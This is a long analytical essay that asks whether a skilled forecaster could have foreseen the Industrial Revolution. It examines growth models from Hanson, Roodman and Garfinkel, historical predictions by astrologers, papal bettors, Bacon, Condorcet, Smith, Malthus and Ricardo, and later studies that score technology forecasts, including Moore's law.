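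All these forecasts assume a constant growth rate. A cleverer forecaster might have noticed that the rate could change, and there are two well-known ways to model that.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson treats history as a few long periods of steady growth, separated by jumps to a much faster rate. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models world output as a sum of several quantities, each of which doubles at its own fixed interval. A fast-growing quantity can start out too small to notice, but it eventually overtakes the slower ones and sets the pace for the whole economy. The best fit has four such modes:

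| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| (no clear interpretation) | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson thinks the third mode appears only because the change from farming to industry was gradual. He prefers a version that allows for gradual change and has only three modes, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. In that version, the industrial mode doesn't overtake farming until 2020.

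Hanson assumes that the next jump in growth will resemble earlier ones. His preferred version suggests a new mode within a century, with output doubling every week or two. We can apply the same method in 1400, when the only jump on record within the human economy was from hunting to farming. Hunting lasted for 8.7 doublings of output. If farming also lasted for 8.7 doublings, at 860 years each, it would end around 2780. Farming grew about 270 times as fast as hunting, so if the next jump were as large, output would double roughly every three years.

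This forecaster would have expected a revolution, which is impressive, but a thousand years too late and much faster than the real one. Even that forecast uses information she could not have had, since Hanson estimated how fast the farming economy grew partly from data after 1400.

A forecaster in 1750 could have looked for the new growth mode while it was still small. Hanson's best candidate is science. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years from 1650 to 1750 and every 15 years after that, while world output took about a century to double. But Hanson points out that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them, so the forecaster would have needed a reason to think science was an exception.

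### Roodman's accelerating growth

Roodman's model has no separate periods. The growth rate depends on the size of the economy, Y:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here s sets the overall speed, and δ is a small constant for gains or losses that don't depend on size. The important number is B. If B is zero, growth is constant apart from the shocks. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, as we might expect if more people have more ideas and everyone can use the same idea at once. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the first term by about 46%.

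If we ignore δ and the shocks, the equation has a simple solution:

Y = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

where t is the current year and T is the year in which output becomes infinite. Nobody expects infinite output, but the formula can be useful well before then. Roodman estimates s at 0.000147. Starting from $190 billion in 1400, T is about 2081, and output in 1900 is about $2,100 billion. The actual figure was about $2,040 billion.

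This result is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Roodman estimated s and B from data up to 2019, which include the Industrial Revolution. For a fairer test, he fitted the model only to the data before each date and then simulated many possible paths to that date. According to his account for Open Philanthropy, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from data up to 1700, so only about one path in twenty grew as much as the real economy did. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those dates included earlier industrial growth.

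If the model were right, the chance of three results in a row above the 90th percentile would be 1 in 1,000, and the chance of such a run somewhere among the 14 dates Roodman tested would be about 1 in 100. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, by contrast, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

A forecaster in 1700 who used this model would therefore have given about a 5% chance to growth as fast as what followed. That is too low to count as predicting the Industrial Revolution, but much better than calling it impossible. The forecast is also mostly about population, which rose by 73% between 1700 and 1820, while output per head rose by only 8% and steam engines contributed very little to overall growth.

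There is no such percentile for 1400. Roodman's published percentiles start at 1600 because the fitting procedure often fails to converge for dates before about 1500.

### Whether the early data show any acceleration

Ben Garfinkel thinks the problems begin with the data, before the fitting procedure. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he found very little evidence that growth has accelerated with the size of the economy since farming began. That idea owes much to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, and as far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman takes his population figures for the same period from the source Kremer used.

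We can see how much depends on those figures by calculating growth rates from Roodman's series:

| Period | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.13% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1400 | 0.11% |

Growth speeds up, then falls by two-thirds, then partly recovers. Suppose the forecaster of 1400 ignores shocks and fits Roodman's kind of curve to these five periods, using a straight line through the logarithms of growth and output. She gets a B of about 0.55, which happens to match Roodman's, but a lower s. She forecasts output of about $460 billion in 1900, less than a quarter of the actual figure. If she leaves out the first period, B falls to 0.08, which implies nearly constant growth, and her forecast falls to about $300 billion. So most of the evidence for acceleration before 1400 comes from an estimate that the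 world had four million people in 10,000 BC and five million in 5000 BC.

Later figures are uncertain too. Roodman uses a published error margin of ±75% for the year 1, which puts the population between 42 million and 294 million. Population growth from then until 1400 could therefore have been anywhere from 0.01% to 0.15% a year.

Roodman objected in the comments on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the post mostly tests whether B is 1, as Kremer had found, when any B above zero is enough for runaway growth. He's right, but Garfinkel's own regression on population up to 1700, reported in the same comments, gives B a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data can't rule out constant growth.

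Another commenter had a better argument for acceleration. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have been slower before. But the commenter conceded that this argument also depends on the figure for the year 0. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

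Garfinkel proposes instead a one-off change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, which he considers at least as consistent with the evidence. The commenter replied that growth has plainly accelerated since 1500 and that a model with a few sudden jumps fits those centuries badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a jump. Most of this argument is about what happened after 1500, which a forecaster in 1400 could not have observed. She could not have found a trend in either case, because there was none if Garfinkel is right, and the record up to 1400 was too noisy to show it if the commenter is right.

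### On trend, or an unlikely escape

Some people have nonetheless described industrialisation as the continuation of a trend. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the revolution appears "almost perfectly on trend" on one graph. The group calls this a very crude analysis and says it hasn't investigated the question and has no considered view.

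The graph compares the size of the world economy with the time it took to double, both on logarithmic scales. It can show that growth was normal for the economy's size, but not that anyone should have expected the economy to reach that size by 1820. Logarithmic scales also make large deviations look small. On Roodman's similar graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line, although his statistical test finds that industrial growth was unusually fast.

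Slate Star Codex's *1960* makes the much bolder claim that economic progress has always pointed at the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two, and that an Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods could have worked this out. The post relies on a different graph, but Roodman's series does not support the claim. A Roman in the year 1 who fitted the crude curve from the previous section to the three periods up to his own time would predict infinite output around the year 300. The forecaster of 1400, using all five periods, would predict it around 2690.

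The opposite view is that the Industrial Revolution was an unlikely escape from a stable agrarian order. *All of the Currently Live Theories of the Causes* (DeLong, 2026) lists rival explanations of Europe's rise, including geography, institutions and political fragmentation. Proposed starting dates range from 800 to 1776. One reader, Martin Wolf, suggested that most of these explanations could be right together, because the escape was very improbable and needed a lot of luck.

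DeLong replied with an idea he attributes to Cosma Shalizi, who calls it a "flight of fancy". If we could rerun history many times from the start of farming, most runs would end in something like the Ottoman or Mughal empires around 1600, with soldiers and officials living off peasants' taxes. Such empires would rise and fall without industrialising. DeLong had a chatbot write out the argument, so it's a conjecture. In his lecture slides, he gives rough numbers for such a world, with ideas growing 0.15% a year and a fifth of today's population living on $3 a day, and asks his students whether it is plausible.

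In ACOUP's *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022), the historian Bret Devereaux considers what industrialisation may have required. According to the summary in *Why didn't the Roman Empire have an industrial revolution?*, he argues that Britain industrialised by a very specific path. It had coal mines that needed pumping out, steam engines to pump them, and a textile industry ready to put the engines to another use. Rome had none of these, and Devereaux isn't sure that any other path would have worked. If no other path would have, world output was the wrong evidence for the forecaster of 1400, who should have studied mines instead.

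But we have only one history, so it's hard to say how unlikely the escape was. Another of DeLong's readers suggested that escape was the normal outcome, and that the Mongols and Timur had prevented it in most of Eurasia. *Dumb Luck in Historical Development* (DeLong, 2016) quotes the economist Dietz Vollrath, who guesses that luck may account for over half of Europe's lead. That much luck wouldn't mean the escape itself was unlikely, because Europe could have been lucky to come first even if someone was bound to industrialise eventually.

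Roodman's model doesn't settle the matter either. When he fits it to data from a million years ago onwards, it implies a 98% chance that the human economy would never have taken off. If he counts only one year in ten after 1950, the chance falls to 61%. When the data start in 10,000 BC, the same change reduces the chance from 15% to practically zero. An estimate of Stone Age farmers' prospects shouldn't depend so much on how he counts the years after 1950, so I wouldn't put weight on any of these figures.

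If the escape really was unlikely, even an ideal forecaster with perfect data would have given it a low probability in 1400. Claim (a) would then be true of any confident prediction.

### Models built after the event

Everyone who built these models knew that the Industrial Revolution had happened. Roodman refitted his model using only data from before 1700, but he had chosen an equation in which growth can accelerate because he was trying to explain a history in which it did. Someone in 1700 could just as reasonably have chosen a model in which empires grow and collapse, with Rome as the main example, and that model would have given the Industrial Revolution a much lower chance than 5%.

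By the middle of the eighteenth century, output data could have shown that growth was speeding up. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's estimates to date the doublings of world output. The doubling that ended in 1000 took about 1,000 years, the one that ended in 1570 took 600, and the one that ended in 1765 took 200. Anyone who knew those three numbers might have guessed that the next doubling would be faster still, and it took about 100 years. In 1400 only the first of the three was complete. Claim (a) is therefore much more convincing about 1400 than about 1750, at least for forecasts based on output.

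But nobody knew those numbers in 1750 either, because they are modern reconstructions. DeLong introduces his own long-run figures to students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Some of the reconstructions are calculated from a formula. Roodman fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that output per head rises and falls with population, so his series shows output per head falling between 1300 and 1400. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, because there were fewer workers.

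Even a perfect record would have left out some of what mattered. Garfinkel notes that potatoes and maize from the Americas are thought to be a major cause of the rise in population after 1500. A complete count of the world's people in 1400 would have included the people in the Americas who grew these crops, but a forecaster in Europe couldn't have learned from it that ships would soon bring the crops across the Atlantic.

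## What people predicted before and during the Industrial Revolution

Nobody in 1400 had figures for world output, but some forecasts from the time survive. They allow a rough check on premise 1 of the argument, that the forecaster of 1400 was much better than her contemporaries at predicting coups, wars and famines. A few old texts also came close to predicting modern technology, and while Britain was industrialising, three major economists wrote down what they expected.

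### Who made forecasts, and about what

Most professional forecasters of the period were astrologers. *John Dee and the sciences* describes how Elizabeth I of England and her chief minister both drew on the astrology of the mathematician John Dee. Humbler clients went to other astrologers, such as Simon Forman, who recorded about 1,800 consultations a year in the 1590s, according to *Casebooks in Early Modern England*. Few forecasting tournaments have included that many questions. But most of Forman's clients asked about their health, so even if we could score all his forecasts, we would learn little about his skill at predicting coups.

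Some astrologers tested their methods. The University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Weather Prediction* describes how the Danish astronomer watched the sky through the twelve days of Christmas in 1564 to see whether they foretold the weather of the coming months. From 1582 he kept a daily weather record, and he warned readers not to expect too much. Astrology kept its authority despite large failures. Les Enluminures, a manuscript dealer, describes an almanac that listed sixteen planetary conjunctions in the watery sign of Pisces for February 1524 and vaguely promised drastic change. Many people expected a great flood, but none came.

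Merchants and ambassadors relied more on handwritten newsletters and dispatches. These mostly reported what had already happened, so they contain few predictions to score. Bets are much easier to score, and sixteenth-century Romans bet heavily on who would be the next pope.

Vaughan Williams and Paton (2015), in *Forecasting the Outcome of Closed-Door Decisions*, collected the odds that brokers in Rome offered. Odds of 100 to 30 mean that a bettor who stakes 30 wins 100, which is a fair bet if the chance is 30/130, or 23%. The table applies the same conversion to the winners of five elections:

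| Election | Winner | Odds on the winner | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1503 | Piccolomini | 100 to 30 | 23% |
| 1521–22 | Adrian of Utrecht | outsider, odds unknown | – |
| 1549–50 | del Monte | 5 to 1 (at the opening) | 17% |
| 1590, first | Castagna | 100 to 22 | 18% |
| 1590, second | Sfondrato | 10 to 1 | 9% |

In a typical election of the time, 40 to 50 cardinals took part, so the base rate for any one of them winning was 2–3%. In four cases out of five, the odds implied a chance several times that for the eventual winner. (The true figures would be slightly lower, because brokers set odds that leave them a profit.) This is some evidence that people in the sixteenth century could beat the base rate on a familiar political question.

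The betting on papal elections isn't strong evidence of forecasting skill, though. Bettors gave Cardinal Pole about a 49% chance in 1549 and Cardinal Paleotti a 70% chance in 1590, and neither won. Vaughan Williams and Paton call the record patchy. Much of the accuracy may have come from leaks. The Venetian ambassador reported in 1549 that the cardinals' attendants were sharing bets with merchants. In 1590 two cardinals secretly agreed to back Sfondrato and won fortunes by betting on him the day before his election. Inside information like this wouldn't help anyone predict other kinds of events.

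These odds also pool many people's opinions. Villard, in *The Gamblers' Conclave*, describes betting slips, often resold, that combined rumours and information from all over the city. To find a skilled individual, we would need one person's bets over many elections. The account book of a Florentine merchant, Dinozzo Lippi, survives, and *Putting a Price on the Throne of Saint Peter* (2024) examines it in detail, but his partnership was for a single election. The popes soon put a stop to the betting, which disappeared after 1592, according to Hunt (2015) in *Betting on the Papal Election in Sixteenth-Century Rome*.

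No comparable record seems to exist for coups or famines. Forecasters may have been able to beat the base rate on famines. The historian W. G. Hoskins counted roughly one very bad English harvest in six between the late fifteenth and mid-eighteenth centuries, and thought bad harvests came in runs because hungry farmers ate part of the next year's seed. Someone who noticed this could have raised her forecast after a bad year, but we can't check whether anyone did so consistently.

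Francesco Guicciardini is probably the best witness on coups. His *Ricordi* collects maxims from a career spent governing cities and advising popes, and some of them would suit a modern forecasting handbook. He recommends predicting what a prince will do from the prince's habits rather than from what would be reasonable. He also warns that declines and changes of government take much longer than people expect. His own city, Florence, was an example. When he wrote, it had held out for seven months against armies that nobody thought it could resist for seven days. It did surrender, as people had predicted, but only after a few more months.

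Yet Guicciardini doubted that anyone was much good at forecasting. In a maxim translated in *Medieval Wisdom for Modern Politics* (2025), he writes that the forecasts of the wise, on close inspection, differ little from the guesses of people "considered less wise", especially on details. An earlier draft said only that the wise are nearly always wrong. The later version applies the right test of skill by comparing them with other people. Guicciardini never published any scores, and his own largest forecast went badly. He urged the pope to join a league against the emperor in 1526, and the emperor's troops sacked Rome the next year.

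So someone in 1400 may have had the forecasting skill that premise 1 describes, but nobody at the time could have told her apart from a lucky astrologer.

### Three people who came near

Around 1260 the English friar Roger Bacon wrote a letter on the marvels that art and nature can produce. He described large ships that would need no rowers and only one man to steer, carts that would move fast without animals, and a flying machine with a man inside turning a crank to beat its wings. Modern readers can easily see this as a forecast of steamships, cars and aircraft.

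But Bacon believed that most of these devices had existed in antiquity and that people had built some in his own time, so he wasn't forecasting them. He admitted that he had never seen the flying machine. He gave no dates, and apart from the wings he hardly explained how any of the devices would work. He wrote about them because he trusted ancient wisdom and believed that Christians would need such inventions against the Antichrist. He did make one forecast about politics and religion that we can score. Relying on an Arabic astrologer, he expected Islam to collapse within about thirty years, and it didn't. His record on other questions is therefore poor, and his success with machines owes a lot to the lack of dates, which made it impossible for those claims to fail.

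Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, is a better candidate. His *New Atlantis*, published soon after his death in 1626, describes an island with a state research institute. Its staff collect foreign books, run experiments and look for uses for the results. They have boats that travel under water, "some degrees of flying in the air", pipes that carry sound over long distances, and caves for preserving things by cold. Admirers of the book tend to leave out the institute's perpetual motion machines, which are impossible.

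In *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon gave a reason to expect new inventions without knowing what they would be. Suppose, he said, that someone had described the effects of cannon before anyone had invented gunpowder. Listeners would have tried to imagine a stronger catapult and would hardly have thought of an explosion. The compass and silk had been just as hard to imagine. Bacon concluded that nature probably still held many useful things unlike anything yet known. He was arguing from a base rate, with surprising inventions as the reference class. He added that organised research would speed up such inventions.

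That was a good argument, and it identified something many historians think contributed to industrialisation. But it fell well short of a forecast, because Bacon didn't say when his institute would produce results or predict that ordinary people's incomes would grow for generations. He was Lord Chancellor and had long experience of politics, but he left no record of forecasts to score, and his impeachment for bribery in 1621 seems to have surprised him.

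The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician who worked on probability and voting, came closest to predicting what happened. In 1793–94, while hiding from arrest by the French revolutionary government, he wrote a sketch of human progress in ten epochs, the last of them in the future. He argued that if we can predict natural events once we know their laws, we should be able to predict the human future from its history. He expected less and less land to yield more and more food, workshops to produce more with less labour, and lifespans to keep increasing with no known limit. If population threatened to outgrow the food supply, he thought people would choose to have fewer children. He also predicted the end of slavery, equality between the sexes, and insurance schemes that would support people in old age.

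This prediction is far more specific than either Bacon's, and much of it came true in the richer countries. He extrapolated from the growth of knowledge through nine epochs, arguing that each advance made the next one easier, and he saw no sign of a limit. But he gave no dates or growth rates, and his argument did not involve steam power. He also expected inequality between nations to disappear, whereas industrialisation greatly increased it for over a century.

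Condorcet judged politics badly, although he practised it. He drafted a constitution that the revolutionaries rejected, misjudged how dangerous it was to criticise the one they preferred, and died in prison in 1794.

### Three economists who expected limits

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines went into commercial use. Smith expected Britain to keep growing, and thought that wages rise while a country is getting richer. But he believed that a country's soil, climate and position limit how rich it can become. Once a country reached that limit, wages and profits would both be low. He wasn't sure that any country had ever reached it. He mentioned steam engines to illustrate how workers think of labour-saving tricks.

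Smith's political forecasts were mixed. He suggested that American tax revenue might overtake Britain's in little more than a century, and the American economy did overtake the British one in the 1870s. But he called it absurd to expect that Britain would ever fully adopt free trade, and Parliament had mostly adopted it within about eighty years.

David Ricardo worked out the limit in more detail in 1817. As population grows, farmers have to cultivate worse land. Food becomes more expensive, so employers must pay higher money wages to keep workers alive, while the owners of good land collect higher rents. Profits shrink until nobody has a reason to invest, and growth stops in what economists call the *stationary state*. The HET Website, a history of economic thought, says that Ricardo's school considered this end inevitable, although trade and technical progress might postpone it. Ricardo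 saw foreign trade as the main escape, and *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* explains that landlords blocked it by supporting the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports.

Ricardo is the only one of the three with a financial record on familiar questions. He had made a fortune on the London stock exchange, where prices moved with wars, harvests and governments. In June 1815 he held a large share of a new government loan through the battle of Waterloo and profited greatly from the victory. Thomas Malthus, his friend and rival, had a small share of the same loan and asked Ricardo to sell it early.

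Malthus wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, partly to refute Condorcet. He argued that when wages are above subsistence, people marry earlier, more of their children survive, and the population grows. But land is limited, so more people means less food per worker, and wages fall until growth stops. To illustrate this, he took Britain's population as 7 million and supposed that it could double every 25 years if nothing stopped it, as in America. He allowed the food supply to increase every 25 years by enough to feed another 7 million, which he thought generous. After a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. He concluded that hunger, disease or late marriage would have to hold the population back.

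Malthus's model described earlier centuries very well. The Black Death killed a large part of England's population, and wages rose. The population recovered between 1500 and 1650, and wages fell steeply. But the model failed within a lifetime of the *Essay*. Britain's population rose from 10.5 million in 1801 to 20.8 million in 1851, so wages should have fallen steeply again. Historians disagree about whether wages had risen a little or a lot by 1850, but they had not collapsed, and by 1900 workers were much better off, with 37 million people in the country. The population had grown about three and a half times in a century, which was within the fivefold increase in food that Malthus had allowed for, so his mistake was to think that the larger population would have to be poor.

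### Why they expected limits

The historian E. A. Wrigley thinks these economists had an excellent reason for their mistake. He calls the economies they knew *organic* (Wrigley 2003), meaning that almost everything people made came from plants or animals. Food, wool, timber, leather, firewood and the hay that fed horses all needed land. A country that wanted more of one had to accept less of another or get more out of each acre, which becomes harder as farmers use up the good land.

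Coal removed this limit. An acre of woodland yields, very roughly, as much heat each year as a ton of coal. By 1800 Britain was mining about 15 million tons a year, and replacing that coal with wood would have taken 15 million acres of woodland, or about two-fifths of England and Wales. Once steam engines could turn heat into motion, coal could also replace muscle. The economists saw coal being burned every day but didn't realize that it had invalidated the one assumption their limits depended on.

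Other historians of economics read Smith and his successors more kindly. They argue that these economists saw growth as the normal condition of a well-governed country, and placed the stationary state so far off that it may have been only a theoretical device. Ricardo did write in 1820 that even the richest country in Europe was still far from that state. But someone who predicts that growth will continue for a long time and then stop has not predicted that incomes will multiply.

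*On the Accuracy of Some Past and Present Forecasts* (Engerman, 2005) is mainly about timing. Engerman, an economic historian, writes that forecasts can fail because the model is wrong or incomplete, an unexpected shock arrives, the data are bad, or the forecaster's politics distort the forecast. He thinks people pay too little attention to another problem, that forecasters say where a process will end without working out how long it will take.

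One of his examples is Malthus, who in 1803 expected a shortage of resources to slow Britain's population growth in three or four decades, and still gave that figure in 1817. To his credit, Malthus changed his mind after the census of 1821 and put the slowdown off for a century. Growth had slowed by 1921, but mainly because richer and better-informed parents were having fewer children, as Condorcet had suggested.

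Several of Engerman's other cases involve people with plenty of practical experience. Lord Sheffield predicted in 1784 that independent America would go on buying British manufactures for a long time, and it did so for decades. Thomas Jefferson thought the Louisiana Purchase would let Americans remain a nation of farmers for a thousand years. He called the plan for the Erie Canal "little short of madness", and in 1822 he still believed New York was a century too early. The canal opened three years later and was a great success. Both men assumed that things would go on much as before, which was right for trade, where little changed, but wrong for transport.

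Practical men did not always do well on familiar questions either. Slave traders in Richmond, Virginia, sent their customers newsletters about prices. In January 1861 one firm saw "an upward tendency" in the market. Engerman finds no sign that the traders expected the Civil War, which began that April, even though they had strong financial reasons to anticipate it.

### Whether a good record helped

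Claim (b), that the skilled forecaster would have done no better than other people, fits these cases quite well. Ricardo, who had the best record on familiar questions, expected growth to end. Condorcet came nearest to the truth despite having one of the worst records. Francis Bacon had the best argument, but he has no record on familiar questions to compare.

This could even be read as support for claim (c), that a good record is a warning sign, though the habit that can make a forecaster miss a great change also protects against false alarms. Someone who has learned Guicciardini's lesson from long experience, that great changes take longer than expected, will usually be right, but would have made Jefferson's mistake about the canal. Engerman gives two examples of false alarms that a sceptic would have avoided. An Englishman warned in 1624 that the country would soon suffer badly from a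 lack of wood, and Andrew Carnegie stockpiled oil in 1862 because he thought it would run out.

Claim (c) also requires that less skilled people did better, and we have no sign that they did. As far as we know, ordinary Londoners in 1817 didn't expect an industrial revolution either, though they didn't publish theories about it.

Six people are far too few to show whether skill at forecasting familiar events carries over to technological revolutions. Even if we had exact scores for the two Bacons, Condorcet, Smith, Malthus and Ricardo on both kinds of question, the correlation would have to be above about 0.8, or below −0.8, to rule out chance by the usual standard. We would need about 200 people to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.2.

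These six aren't a random sample, either. We remember Roger Bacon's ships and carts because ships and carts like them now exist. Dee's source on numbers, the philosopher Pico della Mirandola, calculated that the world would end on 1 January 2000. Histories of prediction rarely include this forecast, though it was far more precise than anything in Bacon's letter. The merchants who were best at predicting harvests and wars mostly recorded no opinion about the distant future, so the people we would most like to compare with Condorcet are missing.

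Generous scoring adds to the problem. Condorcet gets full marks if "more with less labour" counts as predicting the Industrial Revolution. If a forecast has to include a date or the use of coal for power, he and everyone else discussed here score zero, which would seem to support claim (a) whether or not it is true.

The evidence against domain experts is clearer. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo understood economies better than almost anyone else of their time, and Malthus and Ricardo wrote when steam engines were already in use around them. Their knowledge made them confident about a limit that was disappearing. Practical knowledge of technology seems to have helped more. Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines and had studied factories closely, argued in a book of the 1830s that as coal became more expensive, people would probably invent other sources of heat long before it ran out,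 perhaps using power from the sea. Thirty years later, the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that more expensive coal would check Britain's progress within a century. Engerman judges that Jevons was close on the date of Britain's relative decline but wrong about the cause. Babbage better predicted how people would respond, but by his time the revolution was well under way, and he had already seen one source of power replace another.

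## How later forecasts of technology turned out

Babbage and Jevons each left only a few forecasts. By the 1960s, research institutes and government agencies were producing hundreds of technology forecasts, many with dates that have now passed. Researchers have since scored them, so we can test claim (a), that nobody could have foreseen the change, on much more evidence than six famous writers provide.

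### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

The best-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked how many had arrived. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Albright had eight experts independently rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true.

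About 45% of the forecasts passed. The figure was about 80% in computing and communications and below about 50% in every other field. The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and those it rated lowest included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

It's hard to say whether 45% is good, because nobody asked other well-informed people in 1967 about the same 100 innovations. But Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with about 90–95% of the forecasts. If they gave each one a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser rejects a weaker reading of what they wrote because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave them chances of up to about 83%,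 so the chances they gave the main list must have been higher.

### Success rates from 14% to 76%

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts from many sources. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted year, on either side of that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons.

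The rule allows larger errors at longer horizons, so a forecaster in 1400 who predicted an industrial revolution for 1800 could have been off by 120 years in either direction and still been counted as correct. Fye and colleagues also found that expert opinion was the best guide to whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up on long horizons from the same consultancy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the 30% rule to forecasts about technology, population, energy and other subjects. This time the success rate barely changed with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond that. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time. The steep fall after ten years in the earlier study may therefore be due more to the forecasts in that sample than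 to long horizons in general.

Mullins found that forecasters who extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert opinion and an estimated 21% for random guessing. The 16% is weak evidence about experts in general, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but for expert opinion the statistical test shows only that it was not significantly worse than guessing.

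Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76.

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | Judges | Result |
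|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, from one book | up to 33 years | eight experts | about 45% right |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | mostly up to 20 years | the research team | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, from 16 reports | 10 years or more | the research team | 35% right |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from five sources | 20–30 years | ten Army scientists | average score 0.76 |

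These figures differ partly because the researchers scored forecasts so differently. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if any advanced country had a fully tested system by 2020, even if no army used it, and they did not penalise forecasts of things that arrived early. They also removed qualifications from the original forecasts, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". Their list includes one forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and another that no aircraft would carry laser weapons, so one of the two was almost certain to earn marks. The choice of forecasts and rules affects the score even for a single book. Albright's panel gave *The Year 2000* about 45%, while Mullins, who checked 32 of its forecasts, gave it 37.5%.

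### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that we can learn little from old forecasts about how accurate such forecasts are. Many are too vague to score. The RAND report, for example, predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The same report predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although vaccines against individual diseases were already common when the report came out.

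Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so we can't check their calibration. We usually can't compare them with others who forecast the same questions, so a high success rate may only mean that they chose easy ones. Few had much reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check the results. Muehlhauser found no study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all these problems. Some forecasters have since made scoring easier. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published technology predictions in 2018 with dates running to 2050, and in *Predictions Scorecard* (2019) he began grading them every year.

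All of these researchers started from predictions and asked whether they came true, rather than starting from important technologies and asking whether anyone had predicted them. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work. For the forecaster of 1400, it matters even more than the previous problem, because a study of this kind would have left out the Industrial Revolution, which nobody in 1400 had predicted.

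The studies refute a sweeping version of claim (a), that nobody can say anything useful about technology decades ahead. But most of the successful forecasts were about improvements to existing technologies, such as lasers and satellites. Such improvements are much less novel than the first industrialisation.

### Why computing was easier to forecast

Albright thinks forecasters did well on computing because its capabilities were already rising and its costs falling in 1967, which gave them a trend to extrapolate. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military technology, where forecasts about information systems averaged 0.87 for accuracy and forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain the difference from their data.

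The most famous of these trends is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the estimate to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years gives about 53 million by 2000 (2,300 × 2^14.5). The Pentium 4, which Intel released that year, had 42 million.

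That is a remarkable success, but it relies on the 1975 rate, which Kahn and Wiener did not have. The most advanced chips of 1965 had about 64 components. Doubling that every year would have given about 2 trillion by 2000, roughly 50,000 times too many. The trend was so strong that a forecaster who made this mistake would still have been right that businesses everywhere would use computers, because that only required computers to become much cheaper.

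A trend helps a forecaster only if it continues. Airliners cruised at about 170 km/h in the late 1920s and about 900 km/h in 1967. At that rate of growth they would have reached about 3,500 km/h by 2000, but nearly all of them still flew at about 900. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who projected past progress forward from 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

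In 1967, airliners had four decades of rising speeds behind them, while the graph in Moore's 1965 article covered only six years. Albright's explanation is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't show how anyone could have known which trend would last. An engineer might have known that air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, whereas no limit was so close for shrinking transistors. Domain experts should have an advantage on such questions. Chip-makers also helped to keep their own trend going. According to Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the semiconductor industry adopted Moore's curve in its official planning.

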